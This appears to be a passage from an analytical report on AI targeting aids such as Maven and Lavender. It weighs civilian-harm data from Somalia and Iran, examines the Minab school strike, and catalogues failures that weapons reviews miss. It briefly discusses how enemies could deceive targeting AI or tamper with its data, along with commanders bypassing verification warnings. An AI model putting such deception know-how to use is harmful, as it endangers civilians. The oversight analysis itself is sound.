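The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, a difference of that size would appear by chance about one time in four even if the risk had not changed.

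Several other things changed in the same years.

| Change | Likely effect on the recorded toll | Could Maven have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in 2017. | Higher, because commanders no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians | No |
| American forces struck more often. | Higher | Partly, if Maven found more targets |
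| The places and kinds of target may have shifted. | Unknown | Partly |
| Different people collected the reports. | Unknown | No |

The second row is the hardest to deal with. If Maven led to more strikes by finding more targets, the deaths from those strikes are part of its effect, and an analyst who looks only at deaths per strike will miss them. But if the new rules led to the extra strikes, it would be unfair to count those deaths against Maven. The rules also changed in March, about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some of their effect.

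For the last row, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Official figures can't replace that information. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child, from more than a decade of attacks in Somalia. Almost any targeting aid will look nearly perfect if a force scores it against a count like that.

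The Pentagon also keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so Shabibi can compare periods but not strikes made with and without the aid. The Intercept's version of the investigation is headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), which is true but easy to misread as a claim that AI caused the rise. The article names other factors and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. Shabibi's more modest finding, that there is no public evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is sound.

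### Iran

The war in Iran provides far more strikes but no comparison group. Shoker and Dorsey report that American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The pace was higher at first. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a total of 5,500 by 11 March, or roughly 460 a day. A rate of 1,000 a day could have been reached only on the busiest days.

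Airwars counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths, or about one for every eight of the 13,000 targets the US hit, but Israel may have caused some of those deaths. It was also bombing Iran and had hit 3,400 targets by the same date. Five people told the Post that both forces were using Maven. Emily Tripp, the head of Airwars, told Bloomberg that the group had tracked some 300 incidents of civilian harm but that it was difficult to tell which force was responsible, according to RT's *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026).

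A single error can also change the average a lot. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 people killed in the strike on the school in Minab, more than 9 per cent of Airwars' total for the whole war. Without that strike, the campaign would have looked noticeably safer, even with the same aid and the same rules.

### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The American military's preliminary inquiry had concluded by March that the United States was responsible, but President Trump was still disputing this in June.

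The building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016, and that it later had public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency still passed it to Central Command, which was running the war, with a label marking it as a military target. According to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by RT, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site was a school but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official target database.

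Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but that the cause was probably ordinary human error. The newspaper said Claude worked with the Maven Smart System to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. It did not report that Claude had handled the Minab site.

By September, people involved in the internal review were giving Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises. They said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists now took minutes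 instead of hours. Specialists in civilian harm, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, did not assess the site, according to the same account.

The March and September accounts are compatible. People created the false label before the strike, and the software reportedly carried it onto a list that staff did not check enough. Bloomberg's sources are unnamed people describing an unpublished review. If they are right, an AI aid played a part. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates the evidence, because the Pentagon has published no such conclusion.

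Nobody has established whether the school would have been hit without Maven. The planners who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 also relied on outdated information, and they had no AI aid. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, officers are supposed to check it against recent imagery, which would probably have shown a playground at the school. They might have skipped that check because Maven made the list look finished, because they were rushing on the first day of a war, or because they assumed someone else had done it. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need to know whether the site was on a target list before Maven proposed it, and what each officer looked at before approving it.

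The Pentagon's inquiry may contain those details. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. The report does not appear to have come out by early December.

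### The case that AI makes attacks more precise

Governments that use these aids say the aids protect civilians. The White House memorandum of June 2026 makes that claim about AI in general, and Israel's army has said that its targeting unit, which uses the Gospel, produces precise attacks with minimal harm to non-combatants. Academic defenders of military AI argue that tired and frightened people make mistakes that software might avoid.

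The argument is plausible, because an aid can search more records than any analyst and retains the information that a building is a school. It can also free staff time for a second check. Minab gives the argument some support, since software linking the 2019 note to the target database might have prevented the strike.

The published data do not show that this happens in practice, because they do not measure harm to civilians. The Army exercise measured a 97 per cent saving in time, and the Air Force's experiments scored whether plans would work tactically. The word "precise" can also mean either that a missile lands where its operators aimed it or that they aimed it at a lawful target. The strike on the school was precise in the first sense, but distinction depends on the second.

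Critics have no better data than supporters do. Nobody has shown that more civilians died because forces used Maven or Lavender than would have died if analysts had worked alone. The burden of proof therefore stays on the force that wants to use the aid, where Shoker and Dorsey put it.

### A study that could answer the question

A useful study would compare strikes planned with and without the aid under the same rules, in the same places and against the same kinds of target.

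| Part of the study | What it involves | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Record every proposal, including rejected ones, with its data sources and their dates, the software version, the officer's reason and the time spent. | Only the mistakes that reach the news count. |
| Outcomes | Investigators who do not know whether the aid was involved examine a random sample of strikes. | The force marks its own work. |
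| Comparison | Some targets go through planning without the aid. | The aid gets the blame or credit for a change in the rules. |
| Analysis plan | Researchers fix the measures before they see any results. | Someone picks the most flattering figure. |
| Disclosure | An independent body receives all the data and publishes the totals. | The public has to trust a summary. |

Investigators must establish outcomes from evidence outside the target database. If they had scored the Minab proposal against the official record, they would have marked it correct. Where they cannot visit a site, they can use recent imagery, hospital records and phone interviews with residents.

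The fairest comparison would assign the aid at random, for example by having several headquarters adopt it in an order drawn by lot. Randomising whole headquarters is better than randomising single strikes because the comparison then includes the harm from any additional strikes the aid makes possible. Drawing lots adds little risk, since the force is going to introduce the aid in some order anyway. Critics may object to experimenting with civilians' lives, and the objection would be decisive if the force already knew which method was safer, but then it would not need the study.

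A force could also use shadow planning, in which a second team assesses the same candidate targets without the aid and without seeing the first team's answers. Investigators would then closely examine the targets on which the teams disagreed. The study doesn't require any attacks, and the force can hold a strike while it resolves the disagreement. This method shows whether the aid changes individual decisions, but not what happens when the aid speeds up a whole campaign.

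The study would need many strikes. In Somalia, about a fifth of strikes in the later period harmed civilians. Detecting a halving of that share would take about 200 strikes with the aid and 200 without, but Airwars recorded only 217 strikes in four years. In Iran, Airwars recorded 300 incidents of civilian harm among more than 16,000 American and Israeli targets, which suggests that about 2 strikes in 100 harmed civilians, if it found nearly all of the incidents. Detecting a fall to 1 in 100 would take about 2,300 strikes in each group, the same number as in the comparison of an aid with human analysts. A campaign against 13,000 targets is large enough if planners handled some of the targets without the aid.

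Disclosure may be the hardest part to obtain, though it has precedents. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report to Congress that acknowledged those deaths in Yemen. But *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) finds that the military has still not accounted for dozens of other victims from the same year. Slow information does not always explain a lack of disclosure. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the Minab school had been struck. The independent body therefore needs the right to obtain the data and publish its findings without waiting for the command under investigation to release them.

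### What use can add to a review, and what it costs

A review done before a force uses the aid relies on forecasts of how the force will use it. Records from a war can replace those forecasts with facts, such as how many proposals each officer handled, how old the data behind them was, and what share of the flagged buildings were civilian. The ICRC advises repeating a review when new evidence emerges, and the reports about Minab would justify a new review of how Central Command uses Maven under that advice.

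The record also goes out of date. The version of Maven that arrived in Somalia in 2017 recognised objects in drone footage, while the Maven Smart System of 2026 combines many kinds of data and works with a language model. Even a perfect study of the first would reveal little about the second. Results from Iran will apply only to similar software, rules and targets.

More seriously, people would die while the evidence accumulated. If a new aid raised the share of strikes that harm civilians from 2 in 100 to 3 in 100, investigators would need about 3,800 strikes with the aid and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. The aided strikes would cause about 38 additional incidents. At the average in Iran of between five and six deaths per incident, more than 200 additional people would die. Analysts who checked the results as they came in could stop a much worse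 aid sooner, but only after it had harmed civilians.

That is a strong reason to learn as much as possible from exercises and shadow planning first. It is also a reason to study past wars, because examining their records puts no one else at risk. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask the Defense Department about AI in targeting. Congress could start by asking which of the 13,000 targets in Iran were proposed by Maven, how long officers spent on each, and what investigators have since found there.

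## Which failures do reviews and tests miss?

The strike on the school in Minab seems to have started with an old database entry, which testing the targeting software alone could not have found. Other failures can get past a sound review or test because they come from places, data, settings or workloads that nobody examined beforehand. Some have already happened in war, while others are so far only theoretical.

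### A new theatre

A classifier can lose accuracy when buildings, vehicles or weather look different from those in its training images, which is one form of distribution shift. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Project Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old and cover only object recognition, but they show how far accuracy in poor conditions can fall below the average.

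Shabibi writes that Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia. No public data seem to show whether the models were less accurate in Iraq and Syria.

People in a new theatre may also behave differently even if it looks the same. Suppose an aid flags warehouses that trucks visit at night, and 60 in 100 such warehouses in the test region hold ammunition. In a hotter province, traders move food at night to avoid the heat, and only 10 in 100 such warehouses hold ammunition. The aid detects trucks as well as before, but about nine in ten of its flags are now wrong. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images will not raise an alarm, because trucks outside warehouses are familiar.

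Testers can miss a rise in the aid's error rate in a new province because they can only sample places for which they have data. A force can catch the rise by checking a local sample before it attacks anything the aid proposes there. Analysts could check 100 proposals against other sources and stop using the aid if six or more are wrong. With that threshold, they would stop it needlessly about one time in 65 if the error rate is still 2 per cent, and would catch a rise to 10 per cent 94 times in 100.

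### Old records in a working system

A model that works perfectly can still pass on a false record. Suppose 1 per cent of the sites in a target database change use each year, and nobody updates the entries. After ten years, nearly 10 per cent of the entries are wrong, although the software works as well as it did on the first day.

Records become outdated fastest in areas that get little attention. The Minab school stood on a former naval site. Iran's navy was not a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

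Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared old and new satellite images. Whether people or software deserve more of the blame, a review of Maven alone would probably have missed the error, because the false label came from another agency's records and nobody has to conduct an Article 36 review of an old database.

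The Pentagon's target-development platform showed staff repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Anonymous sources told CNN's Cohen that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

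The technology news site The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for an automatic check that would compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. If it flagged 5 per cent of the 13,000 targets in Iran, analysts would have 650 to examine. At 12 minutes each, this would take 130 hours for the whole campaign. The check could not rule out civilian sites among the other 12,350 targets, because public maps omit many clinics and shelters.

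### Changes after approval

An update can lower a targeting aid's error rate and still make the aid more dangerous for some civilians. Suppose the approved version wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 civilian buildings, and a retrained version wrongly flags 15. If the two versions have only five of these errors in common, the update has removed 15 errors and added ten. A report that compares the two rates will show an improvement, even if all ten new errors are clinics. Officers who learned that the aid confuses farm trailers with rocket launchers will not know to check clinics more carefully.

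Retraining can also change what a score means. If the new version scores every building ten points higher and the force keeps its threshold at 80, buildings that used to score 70 will appear on the target list.

Other changes require no retraining. Li and colleagues found that compressing a model can make it comply with the law less often. A new data feed can cause errors even if the model stays the same. If the feed stamps its video with Washington time, trucks that reached a warehouse in the Gulf at noon will seem to have arrived before dawn.

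Developers can catch many of these effects by running the old and new configurations on the same cases and having someone examine every case where the answers differ. They should also recheck the threshold. Assaad and Dorsey point out that commercial developers often correct errors with updates after release, which is harder to accept when the error may already have killed someone. No public report seems to trace a strike on civilians to a software update, so the danger in war is inferred from experiments and how these models work.

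### Tasks nobody approved

Project Maven is the best-documented case of a tool being used beyond its original purpose. It was built to analyse video, but operators experimented with it and repurposed it for targeting, which Assaad and Dorsey call "intention creep". Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that by 2026 American forces were using the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. A review of the video tool could not have covered these later uses, though the Pentagon may have reviewed them in secret.

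Staff can change a language model's role without changing its software, for example if they use it to summarise reports on a town and then start asking it which buildings look military. Testers may have approved the model because its summaries kept 19 out of 20 facts. If the missing fact is that a warehouse hosts a market on Thursdays, the omission is a small fault in a summary, but it could lead to civilian deaths if staff use the model to nominate targets.

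The original testers had no reason to test target nominations, and the staff may not notice that their questions to the model have changed. Someone outside the unit could catch the change by reading a random sample of the questions each month. The force could also require staff to record which tool first suggested each entry on the target list. Software can stop the model from sending its answers directly to the target system, but staff can still retype them.

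### Settings that commanders change

Lowering an aid's confidence threshold adds proposals with lower confidence scores than those it already flagged. Suppose that at a threshold of 90 an aid flags 1,000 buildings, 20 of them wrongly, and at 80 it flags 2,000, 200 of them wrongly. The overall error rate rises from 2 to 10 per cent, but the rate among the 1,000 added buildings is 18 per cent. A commander deciding whether to lower the threshold needs to know the error rate among the added buildings, which testers rarely have a reason to report.

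A higher casualty limit, such as the one Israeli officers described for strikes in Gaza, can increase civilian deaths without making the aid's outputs less accurate. The aid may correctly forecast that a strike will kill 15 civilians, but the force now approves a strike it would once have refused.

Reviews and tests can miss a change to a threshold or casualty limit, because reviewers can easily regard these settings as the commander's business and no engineer has modified the product. The test report is still accurate for the old setting, but the force no longer uses it. To prevent this, the software could refuse any threshold outside the tested range until someone has reviewed the expected errors. Lawyers should also review the casualty limit again whenever it changes, even though no test can show which limit is right.

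### Components that pass separately

The 2019 note about the Minab school was correct, but the analyst had entered it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Separate tests would have shown that the tool stored notes properly and that the database returned its entries properly. They would have missed that the note could not reach the people choosing targets.

Connecting systems can also create false confidence. Suppose two feeds carry the same informant's report, which multiplies the odds that a building is military by four. If the odds were even before, they are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. A data-fusion system that treats the feeds as independent will calculate odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. Both feeds quote the informant accurately, and the error arises only when the system combines them. This example is hypothetical, but several people have described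 the missing connection behind the Minab strike.

Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes in which an aid can automatically cue a weapon for its user. Automatic cueing can remove a pause in which someone might have noticed a mistake.

A force can test whether information about civilians passes through the whole chain to the officer who approves targets. Testers enter a note in one tool that a particular building has become a school, then check whether the officer receives it. They should repeat this for each tool that holds such information. The test takes little time and would have exposed a gap like the one at Minab.

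### Past strikes as training labels

Training an aid on a force's own past strikes may teach it to repeat them. Strike records are poor evidence of what a building was, though their number makes them tempting training data. As Cohen explains, the first two stages of an American battle damage assessment answer basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged its intended target. A record that stops there could count the accurate bombing of a bakery as a success, and the next version of the aid would learn to classify similar bakeries as military.

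Even correct labels can bias a model's next target list. Suppose two districts have the same number of warehouses, and 50 in each hold ammunition. Drones fly more often over the north, so the force finds and strikes 30 ammunition stores there and only 10 in the south. A model trained on those strikes may rate a northern warehouse as three times as likely to hold ammunition as a southern one. If the force then sends more drones north, it will find more stores there, which will seem to confirm the model. A growing share of the civilian warehouses wrongly flagged will also be in the north.

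Viveros Álvarez warns that if fighters misuse one ambulance or school bus, a targeting aid might learn to treat all such vehicles as lawful targets. No public account seems to show a feedback loop in a targeting aid, so the warning rests on argument alone. The closest evidence comes from the American search for couriers in Pakistan, where analysts were reassured that their program's results matched the agency's existing suspicions.

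Tests will miss the feedback loop if their correct answers come from the same strike records used for training. To break the loop, the force should use a strike as a training example only after investigators have established what the target was. It should also investigate a random sample of buildings, including some that the aid never flagged.

### Deception by an enemy

The formula for error-free trials assumes that test cases and real cases come from the same source. An enemy can deliberately break that assumption by reusing a disguise that makes the aid fail, so a failure that testers saw once in a thousand cases may become common.

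Reviews and tests can miss failures caused by camouflage. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Camouflage mainly causes missed targets, which harm the attacker more than they harm civilians. But a force that responds by lowering the threshold for flagging a target will also flag more civilian objects.

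Deception that produces false positives would be worse. Viveros Álvarez warns that inputs designed to trick an aid could make it classify civilian infrastructure as military, and Blanchard and Bruun add that someone could tamper with its data. No public report seems to show that either has led to a strike. The force using the aid would still have to check the target, because under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I an enemy's unlawful use of civilians as shields does not remove the duty to take precautions.

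A review before the war cannot anticipate every way the enemy might deceive the aid. The force can have a separate team try to deceive it, and repeat the exercise as the enemy's behaviour changes. The force should also confirm proposals with a different kind of source, since a disguise that works on camera may not deceive an informant. A sudden change in the number or type of proposals is another reason to pause and investigate.

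### More targets than staff can check

Each proposal on a list may look acceptable by itself even when the staff cannot verify the whole list. The American campaign in Iran averaged about 342 targets a day. If comparing old and new images takes 30 minutes per target, checking them all would take 171 hours a day, which would require 22 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

This calculation suggests that the number of targets alone does not excuse skipping the check. The United States can probably find 22 analysts. It also chose when to start the war, so staff could have checked many of the first day's fixed targets in the weeks before. Checking moving targets is harder, because a result may be out of date within the hour. Blanchard and Bruun warn that faster decisions allow more attacks before better information arrives or anyone discovers that civilians are present.

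If testers give staff one case at a time, or a shorter list than the staff will face in war, they won't discover that the staff have more targets than they can verify. A full-scale exercise would reveal this. If the force limits approvals to what its staff can verify, it should lower the limit when analysts are ill or assigned elsewhere.

### Why reviews leave these gaps

Reviewers developed their methods for weapons such as artillery shells. A shell changes little after approval, and testers can find many of its faults by firing it. Reviewing such weapons one at a time, in their normal or expected use, therefore works fairly well.

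Many causes of a targeting aid's failures lie outside the product. Intelligence staff maintain the records, commanders change the settings, and headquarters decides how many people will check the proposals. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have met the formal criteria of an Article 36 review, because the main problem was how the army used them and how many targets they produced. If so, a force could review an aid honestly, approve it correctly, and still use it in a way that leads to unlawful attacks.

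Reviewers can close some of these gaps by treating the workload, the settings and the connected systems as part of the expected use. But nobody can review an entire headquarters every time someone adds a data feed, and some changes will surprise even the force that makes them. Reviewers therefore also need ways to detect or prevent changes after approval.

### Re-review, logs and automatic limits

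| Failure | Periodic re-review | Logging | Automatic limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New theatre | Catches it with a fresh local sample | Shows where staff use the aid | Can block untested districts |
| Old records | Catches it only if reviewers sample the database | Shows the age of each record | Can hold a target until someone verifies it |
| Updates | Works if each update triggers it | Shows which version made each proposal | Can block untested versions |
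| Unapproved tasks | Works if reviewers read the logs | Shows what staff ask for | Help only until staff retype an answer |
| Changed settings | Usually comes too late | Shows who changed what, and when | Can reject untested values |
| Separate components | Catches it by testing the whole chain | Can show where a fact got lost | Help little |
| Past strikes as labels | Can trace the labels to their sources | Shows which strikes entered the training data | Can exclude strikes nobody has investigated |
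| Deception | Helps, but the enemy may adapt sooner | May show a sudden change | Can require a second kind of source |
| Volume | Can set the daily maximum | Shows the time spent per target | Can enforce the maximum |

Automatic limits help most with changed settings and excessive volume, because software can measure both and stop the process before anyone attacks. They would also help with old records. If CNN's sources are right, commanders at Minab could bypass the warnings they had. A stricter system would have withheld the target until an officer had attached a recent image and signed for it. Officers could still attach an image without looking at it, so the force would have to audit a sample.

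Commanders also need to be able to override a limit in an emergency, such as when the enemy is about to launch a rocket. The system could let them do so for one target at a time, with a recorded reason and a second officer's agreement. That would prevent anyone from dismissing hundreds of warnings at once to have a target list ready for the first day.

Logs help only if someone uses them. Orenstein (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law of armed conflict requires forces to learn from the Minab strike and reform. Yet Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although it might have helped commanders still bombing Iran avoid similar mistakes. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, when analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An American official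 told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. Even so, the military could have passed on urgent warnings about its data without deciding who was at fault.

*U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The AI checks could catch outdated labels if the software compares them with recent images, but not if it relies on the same old records. The new use of AI therefore needs its own review. Testers could start by giving the software the evidence available before the strike and checking whether it identifies the school.
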